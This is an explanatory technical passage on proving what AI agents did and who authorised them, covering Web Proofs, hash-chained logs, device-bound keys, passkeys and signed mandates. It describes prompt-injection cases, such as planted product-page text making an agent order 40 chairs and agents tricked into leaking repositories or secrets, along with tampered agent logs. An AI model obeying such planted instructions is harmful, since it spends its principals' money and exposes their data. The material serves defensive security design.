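### Proving what a hosted model answered

When an agent uses a hosted model, the company that runs the agent can change the model's answer before the agent uses it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats this company, which it calls the host, as the attacker and assumes that the outside services the agent uses are honest.

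Their system starts from an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the agent's model and tools together with the method for checking each one:

AID = (model and its verification method; each tool and its verification method)

agent ID = Hash(AID)

The sample document for a trading agent lists GPT-4o, the provider's address, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads answers. It also contains the public key for verifying the model's proofs. If the company switches models or adds a tool, the agent gets a new ID.

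The proofs must meet a soundness condition. For any attacker with realistic computing power:

Pr[verifier accepts message m with proof π, although m is not authentic] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which works much like a key length, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. A message is authentic if it appears in some valid run of the agent in the AID, either as its output or as a request to one of its tools. So the purchasing company could not attach a valid proof to an order that its agent had never produced. Grigor and colleagues also prove that an agent's overall proof is sound if the proofs for its model and tools are sound, but only against attackers that all of those proofs can withstand.

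For a hosted model they use Web Proofs, notarised records of TLS connections, to solve the problem of the shared keys. The company and an independent notary carry out the company's side of the connection together, so neither can complete it alone, but the notary can't read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the record, and the company later reveals the relevant parts, such as the order, while keeping its password for the service hidden. The model provider doesn't have to change anything.

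Grigor and colleagues put the typical time at under three times that of a direct call. Their measurements show how much this depends on the length of the conversation:

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.5 times) | 7.30 s (3.3 times) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.4 times) | 6.61 s (3.7 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.2 times) | 8.86 s (1.9 times) |
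| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.8 times) | 5.94 s (7.9 times) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.8 times) | 6.03 s (6.7 times) |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models are above the headline figure, because the agent resends the whole conversation with every message and the notary's work grows with the amount of data. The tests used 500-byte requests and one-kilobyte answers, and an agent that reads whole product pages would send much more. Summarising older messages would keep the times down. A wait of several seconds hardly matters for a furniture order, and it didn't matter much for the team's own demonstration, a trading agent that took 5.8 seconds for each notarised decision.

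The method's assumptions are more of a concern. The supplier still has to trust the provider about which model ran. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key, or has the notary's help, can forge proofs. Running the notary inside a TEE reduces this risk but made sessions about 12% longer. Nothing in the proofs shows that they are fresh, so the company could also present an old one unless the conversation includes the supplier's nonce.

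The host can also choose which results to reveal. Suppose the agent picks an overpriced chair in 30% of its runs, and someone at the company takes a commission on that chair. If this person runs the agent five times, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one such order. They can then send that order with a valid proof and discard the other runs. The soundness condition allows this because it requires only that some valid run produced the order.

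### Why running the model again settles nothing

The supplier can't reliably check an order by giving the same model the same input and seeing whether it chooses the same chairs, if the model picks its words partly at random. If an agent chooses one chair 60% of the time and another 40%, two runs agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the check would reject nearly half of all genuine orders. A match would also be weak evidence, because a forger could have written down the more likely choice.

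According to Sokolov, to repeat a run exactly, the attested state would have to include the model's settings for choosing words and the internal state of the random number generator when the model started writing. Recording the generator's seed is enough only if the software resets the generator for each run and always uses the same algorithm.

Rounding also makes a run hard to repeat. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds huge numbers of values in parallel, and the order can differ between machines or software versions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. A repeat would therefore need the same numerical software and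 hardware, as well as every web page as it was at the time of the original run. If the model is closed, the supplier has no copy to run.

Binding the output to an attestation quote records which order the machine produced, whether or not the model would produce it again, so it has to happen at the time of the run.

### Signed action logs

A quote or a Web Proof covers one order, but a dispute often turns on what the agent did before and after it. For that, the company needs a log. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before:

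entry n = (action n, Hash(entry n − 1)), with a signature

Changing an old entry changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry. Similarly, altering a boot loader changes every later value in a TPM register.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind in *Agent Flight Recorder*, covering each action from the agent's proposal to its effects. Each entry includes the rules that applied, any human approval, the documents the agent had read and the versions of its code. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to record it. Each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so a thousand actions would add about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte.

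They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone caught 90% of the edits and deletions. It missed those at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Nguyen and Husain found the same weakness in their log. Storing a combined hash for each batch of entries closed this gap. A company could still keep two complete, internally consistent logs and show them to different customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect the second log only after publishing the first log's batch hashes on a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) avoids using a blockchain for this purpose by sending the log's latest hash with every signed request. The furniture supplier could then use that hash to check any log the company shows later.

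None of this makes the log true or complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the software that runs a coding agent so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain was valid all 28 times because the software that wrote the false records also sealed them. Omissions also happen without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies for format reasons and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records therefore lacked tool calls that the model had made.

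*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that better signatures can't solve this. The agent might have placed three approved orders in March, or it might have placed those three plus a fourth, outside the log, that nobody approved. The log is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the log can confirm that a manager approved every order. Disproving the claim is much easier, because one unapproved order is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

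One way to stop actions from bypassing the logger is to send every tool call through a single gateway that also writes the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running this gateway in a TEE, so that a quote can show that nobody has altered it, but they haven't built this. *Agent Authenticator* records each action when it signs the request, which covers every action that needs a credential. It can't observe local actions such as file edits, so it labels records of them as reported by the agent software.

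Another remedy is to compare the log with a record made elsewhere. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the agent's software and its model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The supplier's order book can also provide this check, but only for orders sent to that supplier. Either comparison is useful only if the company can't edit both records.

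Detecting results that the company discards requires numbered records. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which independent recorders number every event on monitored channels in sequence, including calls to the model, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. If the company ran its agent five times to get the overpriced chair, the log would contain five runs or show that some were missing. The design does not cover unmonitored channels, and the company could still do its trial runs on another machine.

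### The hijacked agent

Even if every part of this chain works, text planted on a product page can still make the agent order 40 chairs when the manager asked for four.

The supplier's checks all pass, even though the manager doesn't want the 40 chairs in the order. The chip is genuine, the quote is fresh, and the program, model and system prompt match their reference values. The data field contains the hash of this order, and the log has an unaltered entry for the purchase. A Web Proof would confirm that the model asked for the chairs.

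Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to infer correct intent from correct cryptography. The hijacked agent's credentials stay valid, so nothing prompts anyone to revoke them. The researchers also consider tying a model's internal activity to its identity, which could show which model did the reasoning but not whether somebody had corrupted it. They leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent.

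Their argument is convincing for measurements in particular. A measurement is useful because the verifier knows the right value in advance. The planted text arrived as data on a web page, which the agent is supposed to read, and nobody can keep reference values for every page it might visit. Hashing more of the agent's input would identify the page exactly but wouldn't show that anything was wrong with it.

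It would help an investigator afterwards, though. If the log contains the hash of each page the agent read, and someone has kept a copy, the company can show where the instruction came from. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this on a simulated injection. Searches of their structured log found the poisoned document and the actions it led to, with no false matches. When they searched a plain text log for the relevant safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct.

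A program could also compare the order with the manager's request. If the manager asked for four chairs and the agent ordered 40, the program would catch the mismatch. But people use agents so that they don't have to specify everything, and a request to furnish the new meeting room contains no number to compare. Behavioural monitoring can limit the damage by stopping an agent whose actions go beyond what its task allows. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents on supercomputers. A mandate signed by the manager with a limit of ten chairs would also have stopped this order, without anyone having to work out why the agent placed it.

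## What a key locked to a device proves about an agent

Most agents don't sign their orders but log in by sending a secret, such as an API key (a long password issued to a program). The service accepts that secret from anyone, so a thief who copies the purchasing agent's API key can place orders from any computer. A key locked to a device is meant to prevent this, and it requires only a security chip, not a protected environment for the whole agent.

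### Secrets that anyone can copy

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a small program called an MCP server connects the model to a tool. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 code repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and used a language model to classify them from their descriptions. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which last a long time and are rarely replaced. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that gives a program a limited token instead of a permanent secret.

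These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain real servers, so the percentages apparently describe some 3,600 servers. The language model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of them. Skverer's employer, Astrix, also sells tools for managing credentials. But even if every unclassified server used OAuth, its share would be only about 35%, well below the share for static secrets. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) partly attributes OAuth's low share to services behind the tools that don't support it, although MCP itself has since March 2025.

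Thieves have already exploited this. *Agent Authenticator* lists five cases, originally documented by Invariant Labs, the Cloud Security Alliance, VentureBeat, GitGuardian and Elastic Security Labs. The last column of the table below shows which attacks copied a secret and which one did not need to.

| Case | Original report | What happened | Copied the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | Invariant Labs | Planted text led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories | No, the agent used its own token |
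| "Comment and Control", 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance | Hijacked coding agents leaked secrets from their working environment | Yes |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | VentureBeat | Malicious repository content led to the theft of access tokens | Yes |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | GitGuardian | Malicious software packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | Elastic Security Labs | A worm stole developers' tokens and spread through the packages they maintained | Yes |

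Some secrets leak without any attack. The same paper cites a GitGuardian survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of which were still valid.

### How a chip proves that it holds a key

The chip generates a device-bound key pair and releases only the public key. When the agent's machine logs in, the service sends a fresh challenge (a nonce), the chip signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key.

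A key stored in an ordinary file could pass the same check, so anyone relying on a key first has to establish where it is stored. Evidence of its location is called key attestation.

*Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) describes how to show that an agent's signing key is held in a TPM. The chip already has an endorsement key that its manufacturer has certified. When the chip creates a signing key, the organisation enrolling the agent encrypts a secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. The agent's machine returns the secret, which shows that the signing key is in the same chip as the endorsement key. The organisation then issues a certificate for the signing key. The agent goes through this process once and reuses the certificate for later signatures.

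Other kinds of hardware use different procedures, which makes checking them laborious. *PKIX Key Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for telling a certificate authority how a hardware module protects a key. The IETF working group's version includes fields for a nonce, the key's purpose and its protection. The key's origin also matters, because if someone created it in software and later imported it into the chip, another copy may still exist.

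Key attestation covers much less than a TPM quote. It describes the key and how it is protected, but an altered purchasing program could use even a perfectly protected key.

### Binding a browser session

When a person or an agent signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. Someone who steals the cookie can get into the account without the password. In April 2026 Google released a defence against this, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), in Chrome for Windows (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). By late May it was on by default for Google accounts in that browser (Google Workspace, 2026, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*).

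The developer guide by Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, sets out the exchange:

1. At sign-in, Chrome creates a key pair, with the private key in secure hardware such as a TPM, and sends the website the public key.
2. The website replaces its long-lived cookie with one that expires soon, after ten minutes in the guide's example.
3. When the cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the next request and asks for a new one.
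4. The website sends a challenge, Chrome signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature and issues a fresh cookie.

DBSC therefore binds one session to one key. A thief can still use a stolen cookie until it expires, and in ten minutes a program placing one order every five seconds could place 120. A supplier worried about this should ask for a new signature with each order.

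An agent that works through Chrome can benefit from DBSC without any changes, because it doesn't require a human gesture. For the same reason, the supplier can't tell from DBSC whether the manager or the agent is using the browser.

Ackerman and colleagues chose to give each session its own key and send websites no attestation data, so that sites couldn't track people. Without that data, a website has no direct proof that a chip holds the key. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft web standard, explicitly offers no guarantee about which device registered the session or about that device's state. If malware is already active at sign-in, it may register a key that the attacker controls.

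With company-wide sign-on, an employee who has already signed in may not need a password for the next site, so malware could complete that second login and register its own key. W3C's remedy is to make the second site use the key from the original sign-on, which works only if the machine was free of malware at the time. Google was still developing this remedy in April.

The protection can also disappear without blocking access. If a device has no secure key storage, the site keeps using an ordinary cookie. If the TPM is busy or the website's renewal service is unreachable, Chrome may send the request without the short-lived cookie and rely on a long-lived one, if the site has kept one. Rubery suggests using the long-lived cookie only to recover from these failures and requiring the short-lived one for sensitive operations. A supplier that accepted either cookie for orders would lose most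 of the protection.

Mistakes can have the same effect. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. Google is also considering software keys for devices without suitable chips, which would make the label "device bound" weaker evidence that a key is held in hardware. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in theft among protected sessions but give no figure.

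### Binding an access token

An agent that calls the supplier's ordering system directly has no browser cookie. It normally presents an OAuth access token, and by default anyone holding the token can use it. An OAuth extension from 2023 called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a key. The token carries a hash of the agent's public key, and with each request the agent sends a short statement signed with the private key. The supplier checks the signature and then compares:

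H(public key that verifies the statement) = key hash in the token

A thief with only the token can't produce the statement. But the supplier has to make this comparison every time, or the token works like an ordinary one. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide register of agents, requires a check like this on every use, though it binds the token in two other ways.

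The DPoP statement covers the address and type of the request but not its contents, so it can't show whether the agent asked for 40 chairs or four. DPoP also doesn't require the private key to be kept in a chip. If the agent keeps it in a file beside the token, malware can copy both. *Agent Authenticator* points out that MCP's authorisation rules use ordinary tokens by default and don't specify where the agent's keys should be kept.

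### Binding a cloud workload

A cloud platform can confirm the identity of the programs it runs because it started them. Under workload identity, the platform gives a running program or container a short-lived credential that names it, so the company no longer has to store a permanent secret on the server. SPIFFE, a standard for such names, identifies workloads within a "trust domain", such as one company's systems.

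The name is only as informative as the platform's rules for assigning it. If the platform gives the name "purchasing-agent" to anything the purchasing team deploys, the agent keeps that name even after someone edits its prompt or replaces its model. Several copies of the agent can also share the name. A stricter platform can check the attestation of a confidential virtual machine and release the key only if the measurements match the expected values. *Agent Authenticator* proposes this for cloud agents, with a new credential for each task.

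The same paper ranks keys on four assurance levels. Software keys are at the lowest level. The second level covers cloud workload identity by itself and keys in a platform's storage without hardware isolation. The third covers keys in dedicated chips such as TPMs. The fourth requires a TEE that isolates the agent's code as well as the key. A supplier could then require a certain level without learning every manufacturer's format.

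| Method | What it binds | Use of a stolen credential elsewhere | What the supplier still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSC | A browser session to a key created at sign-in | Works until the cookie expires | Whether hardware holds the key, and who is using the browser |
| DPoP | An access token to the agent's key | Fails without the key | Where the agent keeps the key, and what wrote the request |
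| Workload identity | A short-lived credential to a named program | May work until it expires, unless a key also protects it | Which copy acted, and whether its model or prompt has changed |

### Copying a key and using it in place

All three methods make a stolen credential less useful on another machine. They protect much less against an attacker who requests signatures on the original machine.

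In 2024, Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* acknowledged that browsers could not protect cookies from malware with the same access as the browser. The W3C draft, whose editors work at Google, warns that any program running as the user will probably still be able to get signatures. Google Workspace describes DBSC as reducing the risk of session theft even if malware is present. These statements are consistent because malware on the machine can misuse the session there but can't easily move it to another machine.

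Locking a key to a device is an improvement over an ordinary API key, which a thief can keep using until somebody notices and replaces it. W3C argues that malware forced to act locally is easier to detect, and when the company removes it, the attacker can't answer the next challenge.

But it also limits what the supplier can infer. Suppose the purchasing agent, a stock-checking script and a piece of malware all run under the same account on the company's server, and each asks the chip to sign an order for 40 chairs. The chip produces three valid signatures, and the supplier can't tell from them which program made each request. According to *Agent Authenticator*, most desktop operating systems can't attest to that. The key also keeps working when someone replaces the agent's model, which is why Nguyen and Husain's key checks never detected a swapped model. So the key identifies a device, or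 the account someone registered it to, but not the model or the agent.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes a way to narrow this down. A separate program with its own privileges controls the keys and signs only for processes it has launched. Each agent has a different key for each service. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so planted text can't cause the model to log in to an impostor's site with the supplier's key. Every signature also includes a counter. If the counter repeats or goes backwards, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it.

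These controls depend on the operating system, and an attacker with administrator access can defeat the check on which process is making the request. The full system has not been built, so the expected results for the five thefts are judgements. Those results also don't depend on hardware alone. For the Shai-Hulud worm, for example, the design also requires a person to approve each publication, because a worm on a developer's machine could otherwise try to publish from there.

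Storing the key in a chip would not by itself have prevented the GitHub case, because the hijacked agent was using its own access. Limiting which repositories the agent could reach would have helped.

### A chip's signature on an email

Drake's proposals for email show how easily a claim about a key can turn into a claim about an author. Drake runs 1id.com, which registers agents in the way the proposals describe. The aim is to let a mail server recognise automated senders by their hardware, and the signature covers a short digest:

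digest = SHA-256(hash of headers, hash of body, time)

Like the hash in a quote's data field, this digest exposes any later change to the order. The headers include the recipient and the message ID, so the supplier can also reject a second copy. Drake recommends accepting signatures up to five minutes old, or an hour if the email has passed through other servers.

In February 2026, Drake presented this as proof that someone had composed the email on a machine with a genuine TPM. In the March text, Drake extended the idea to other hardware but still claimed that a mail server could verify that an email "was composed on a device containing a genuine hardware security component". By April, Drake claimed only that the sending system has access to such a component, and added that the method proves "hardware presence, not message composition locale".

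The April wording is right, because the chip signs any digest it receives, even if an employee wrote the order on a laptop. One sentence in the April introduction still calls the signature proof that the email came from a particular piece of hardware, but the method can't prove that. The abstract also lists software-managed keys among the hardware components, although the draft puts them in its lowest tier because no chip protects them.

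These texts are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed these. In mid-August, Drake's IETF page still listed the April text as the latest version, due to expire on 31 October. The related registry proposal reached version 05 on 27 October. In it, Drake states that a compromised agent or host can use its legitimate key and that the registered identity implies nothing about the model, its software or its behaviour.

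### The cost of a fake identity

Drake also claims that the chips would make it more expensive to create fake identities, regardless of who wrote the message. A spammer can create thousands of email accounts for almost nothing, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. If each identity needed its own chip, the spammer would have to buy hardware, which Drake estimates would cost 20 to 2,000 dollars per identity, compared with 1 to 10 dollars for a registered domain and at most 10 cents for a phone-verified account. A million identities would cost at least 20 million dollars. Once a service has blocked a chip, the chip's owner can't simply register it again under another name.

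In April, Drake wrote that this would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". The argument is strong for spam that earns a fraction of a cent per message, but much weaker for the furniture supplier. Equipping a hundred fake buyers with 20-dollar security tokens would cost about 2,000 dollars, less than the value of one 4,800-euro order.

The estimate also assumes that attackers buy their hardware. Drake acknowledges that someone who takes over 10,000 computers gets 10,000 identities, although a software-only system would allow millions. And many chips don't impose the cost at all:

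- A cloud operator can create any number of virtual TPMs, so they limit customers but not the operator.
- The owner of an Apple device can keep generating new keys in its secure enclave.
- A dishonest registration company could certify software keys as hardware, or invent devices that don't exist.

The purchasing agent runs in a rented virtual machine, so its key would most likely count as virtual. The key could still be hard to steal, but the supplier couldn't treat it as evidence that the company had paid for a separate device. Drake's October text therefore separates scarcity from protection against copying, and no longer relies on a fixed ratio of identities to devices.

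Under the April email proposal, one device could register with several independent issuers and get an identity from each. Mail servers could detect this only by comparing the device's fingerprint, a hash of its certified public key. The October registry proposal instead uses a single worldwide index to prevent a chip that has one identity from getting another elsewhere. One organisation would then control a critical service, and the index still couldn't detect a false entry from a registration company.

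Scarcity also reduces privacy. In Drake's direct method, every recipient sees the same fingerprint for the life of the device. Two suppliers could compare records and discover that they deal with the same purchasing agent, even if the company used different names. A government could use the fingerprints to connect an agent's messages to the organisation behind it. Drake therefore advises against the method for individuals' personal email.

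A more private version hides the fingerprint from recipients. The issuer checks the hardware and signs a separate token for each message, and the agent chooses which facts to reveal. However, the issuer learns when and how often the agent sends email, and Drake requires the issuer to delete these records within 24 hours. The recipient has to trust that the issuer deletes them and that it checked the hardware properly.

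Chrome avoids most of this tracking by using a new key for every session and sending no attestation, but websites then can't count devices. A supplier that only needs to recognise a returning customer could use a separate key for that customer's agent and leave the chip's permanent fingerprint out of its records.

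## Using passkeys to prove that a person authorised the agent

A device-bound key can show which machine signed an order, but not whether the purchasing manager wanted it placed. That evidence has to come from the manager, who may well already have a passkey suitable for providing it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, estimated in 2026 that 5 billion were in use.

### What happens at a passkey sign-in

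Browsers and websites handle passkeys through a web standard called WebAuthn. Its third version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became final in August. In WebAuthn, an authenticator is whatever holds the private key, such as a phone, a laptop's security chip, a USB key or an ordinary program.

When the manager registers with the supplier, the authenticator creates a key pair for that supplier alone, and the supplier stores the public key with the manager's account. Each later sign-in has five steps:

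1. The supplier's server sends a random challenge.
2. The browser adds the origin, which is the address of the page making the request, and tells the authenticator which service is asking.
3. The authenticator finds its key for that service and asks the manager for a gesture, such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. It signs the data and returns the signature through the browser.
5. The supplier looks up the public key and checks the signature and the data it covers.

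The signature has this form:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data followed by SHA-256(client data))

The client data contain the challenge and the origin. The authenticator data contain a hash of the supplier's domain name, several one-bit flags and a counter.

The challenge is a nonce, so reusing an old response fails. The origin protects against phishing. If the manager follows a link to a convincing copy of the supplier's site, the browser reports the copy's address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. This works only if both the browser and the authenticator follow the standard.

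The signature counter can reveal a copied key. Authenticators that use it raise it with each signature, and the supplier stores the latest value. If the supplier has 57 on record and then receives 52, two copies of the key may be in use. Many authenticators leave the counter at zero, especially for passkeys shared between devices, so the supplier can't use it to detect copies of those keys.

### What the flags mean and who sets them

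| Part of the response | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The response is new | The supplier, by way of the browser |
| Origin | The request came from the supplier's own page | The browser |
| "User present" flag | Someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it | The authenticator |
| "User verified" flag | The authenticator accepted a PIN, a fingerprint or something similar | The authenticator |
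| Backup flags | Whether the key may exist on other devices, and whether it has a backup now | The authenticator |
| Counter | How far the authenticator's count has advanced | The authenticator |

The "user present" flag shows only that somebody touched the security key, which anyone holding it can do. The "user verified" flag is stronger evidence because it means the device also ran a check on the user, such as a fingerprint check. But the fingerprint never leaves the device, and the supplier receives only a single bit indicating that the check succeeded.

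Even an accurate "user verified" flag doesn't identify anyone. W3C explains that two verified sign-ins with the same passkey indicate the same user, but that several people who share an authenticator count as one user. If three buyers at the purchasing company all know the PIN of one security key, the supplier can't tell them apart. The flag also doesn't show that the user is allowed to spend the company's money, so the supplier has to settle that with the company when it opens the account.

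W3C also tells services not to count the flag as an authentication factor the first time a passkey sets it, because they have no reason yet to trust the authenticator's check. They should ask for another, equally strong factor then.

Authenticator attestation can give the supplier some reason to trust the authenticator. At registration, the authenticator signs the new public key with a separate attestation key, for which its maker has a certificate. The supplier then learns what kind of authenticator it is. If that model sets "user verified" only after checking a PIN or fingerprint, the supplier can rely on the flag as far as it trusts the maker. Some authenticators sign with the new passkey instead, which adds no evidence about who made them. The browser also affects whether the supplier receives the attestation.

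Attestation can't show whether the manager read and understood the prompt. W3C's definition of consent includes both, but an authenticator can only detect the gesture used to approve it.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays on the authenticator that created it, while a synced passkey can move to other devices, for example through a cloud account, a direct transfer or a manual export. When the authenticator creates a passkey, it sets a flag that shows whether the passkey can be backed up, and this flag can't change later. A second flag shows whether a backup currently exists.

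The supplier can conclude that a signature from a device-bound passkey came from one particular phone or security key, but one from a synced passkey could have come from any device that has received a copy, perhaps including a tablet at the manager's home. Someone who takes over the manager's cloud account may be able to add another device.

A manager who loses a phone can still sign in with a synced passkey. For approving company spending, though, a device-bound passkey with a spare is probably the better choice. In one of W3C's examples, an employer posts each worker a security key with a device-bound passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately. The supplier still needs attestation to confirm that the passkey is device-bound, since an untrustworthy authenticator can set the backup flags to any value too.

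### Whether an agent can use a passkey

People often say that agents can't use passkeys. The usual reasons, given in *Agent Authenticator*, are that every signature requires a human gesture and that a program has no way to enrol. This is a fair description of the standard's intent. W3C defines the gesture as a physical interaction by a user and makes authenticators responsible for ensuring that nothing happens without the user's consent.

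However, the supplier sees only two bits set by the authenticator, not the gesture itself. The standard allows the authenticator to be software on an ordinary computer or to keep its keys on a remote server. If the purchasing company runs an authenticator that sets both bits without asking anyone, its signatures will still verify. Enrolment isn't a reliable safeguard either, because the browser may skip both tests if the user has already agreed to have a passkey and a website asks it to create one without a prominent prompt.

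The password-manager company Dashlane also wants agents to be able to use passkeys. In the FIDO Alliance (2026) announcement of its work on agents, Dashlane described combining browser security with confidential computing so that agents could do this without exposing sensitive data.

If the supplier wants a passkey to show that a person was present, it has to require attestation that the passkey is held in an authenticator it trusts to work only when someone is there. Without attestation, the purchasing company's own equipment could set the "user verified" flag with nobody present. This matters little when the threat is an outsider with a stolen password, but a lot when the company might later deny that its manager approved the order.

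### After the login

Suppose the manager signs in to the supplier's website at 9:00 with an attested, device-bound passkey and a fingerprint. The supplier's server sets a cookie, and at 9:20 an agent in the same browser orders 40 chairs. The order request carries the cookie, which looks the same whether the manager or the agent clicked the button. The passkey signature covers only the 9:00 sign-in challenge.

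Asking for the passkey again at 9:20 would be a limited improvement. The usual challenge is a random number, so the new signature would show that someone approved a request from the supplier's site at 9:20, but not that they saw the figure of 40 chairs.

The company can give its agent authority in three ways.

**The agent works inside the manager's session.** This needs no new technology, and the supplier may not know that an agent is involved. The agent can do everything the manager can do on the site, including changing the delivery address. To stop the agent, the supplier has to end the manager's session too. In a dispute, the supplier can show that the account placed the order, but not whether a person or a program did.

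**The agent receives a limited token.** The manager signs in to an authorisation server, such as the company's identity provider, and agrees to give the agent certain permissions. The server issues an OAuth token that can name both the manager and the agent, list the permitted actions and expire after an hour. The supplier can then tell the manager and the agent apart and revoke either one's access without affecting the other's. Binding the token to the agent's key, as DPoP does, makes a stolen token harder to use. But the server, not the manager, signs the token, so the supplier depends on the server's record of what the manager agreed to. If the purchasing company runs the server, the supplier has to trust that company's record.

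**The manager signs a mandate and the agent signs each order.** The mandate includes the agent's public key and the limits on its authority. The supplier keeps both signatures and can show an arbitrator what the manager allowed and which orders the agent's key signed. If the manager signed with an attested passkey, the company can't easily claim that its own server fabricated the mandate. The drawback is that every supplier has to understand mandates, and somebody has to check each order against the limits.

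### A mandate signed with a passkey

*Agent Authenticator* works out the third arrangement in detail. Nobody has built the full design, so there are no measurements of its speed or usability. Its separate signing program, which controls the hardware-held keys, checks the mandate before it signs. Four keys take part:

| Key | Who or what holds it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The manager's passkey authenticator | Long; the design recommends a device-bound passkey |
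| Identity key | The signing program's hardware | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, one key for each agent and service | Until the mandate expires or someone revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
| Evidence key | The same hardware, apart from the credential keys | Replaced at intervals; signs the action log |

To register the agent, the supplier sends a nonce, and the signing program creates the agent's credential key and attests to it. The program then shows the manager a plain-language draft of the mandate, on the same computer or a phone. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the expiry date and whether the agent may delegate to others. It also sets a minimum assurance level, from 0 for software keys to 3 for a TEE that isolates the agent's code as well as the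 key.

The manager approves it with an ordinary passkey signature, in which the mandate takes the place of the random number:

challenge = Hash(mandate)

Existing authenticators can sign mandates without any change. An attacker gains little by replaying the signature, because the mandate specifies one agent key and one expiry date.

For each order, the agent's key signs a statement containing the supplier's identity and origin, the supplier's new challenge, a hash of the mandate, the assurance level, a counter and the action. The software that launched the agent supplies the origin, as a browser does for a person.

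Two new flags replace "user present" and "user verified". One means that the agent is within its mandate, and the other that a person approved this particular action. The supplier doesn't have to take either on trust. It can compare the order with the mandate itself, and the second flag comes with another passkey signature from the manager:

challenge = Hash(the agent's statement for this action)

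This approval works for only one action, because the statement includes the supplier's challenge and the counter. The manager can give it from their phone while the agent runs in a distant data centre. A company could let its agent buy stationery on the mandate alone and require a fresh approval for anything expensive.

A passkey belongs to one service, so the supplier can check the manager's signature directly only if it has the matching public key. A mandate that covers ten suppliers would need ten passkeys, or one identity provider that all ten accept. The manager also can't read a hash, so dishonest software could display an order for four chairs and ask the phone to sign the hash of an order for 40. The signature would still be valid. A manager who gets 30 approval requests a day may stop reading them, and *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges that this needs user studies.

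The design also offers no defence against someone with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the hardware, a compromised identity provider, or a manager who knowingly approves something harmful. The first gap matters most to the furniture supplier, because a company that administers its own machine has those privileges. Only level 3 offers much protection against a dishonest operator, and that protection is only as strong as the TEE's attestation. The security analysis is informal and leaves machine-checked proofs for later.

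### What the FIDO Alliance, Google and Mastercard are developing

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that two working groups would write standards for agents. The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people delegate actions to agents and how to separate a user's actions from an agent's. The Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, deals with purchases. It started from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which the companies contributed.

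Neither group appears to have published an agent specification since then. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says both are still developing theirs. Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, also points to its certification programmes, which test whether products follow its specifications. Certification could eventually help a supplier decide which software to trust to set a flag or display a mandate accurately, but only once the specifications exist.

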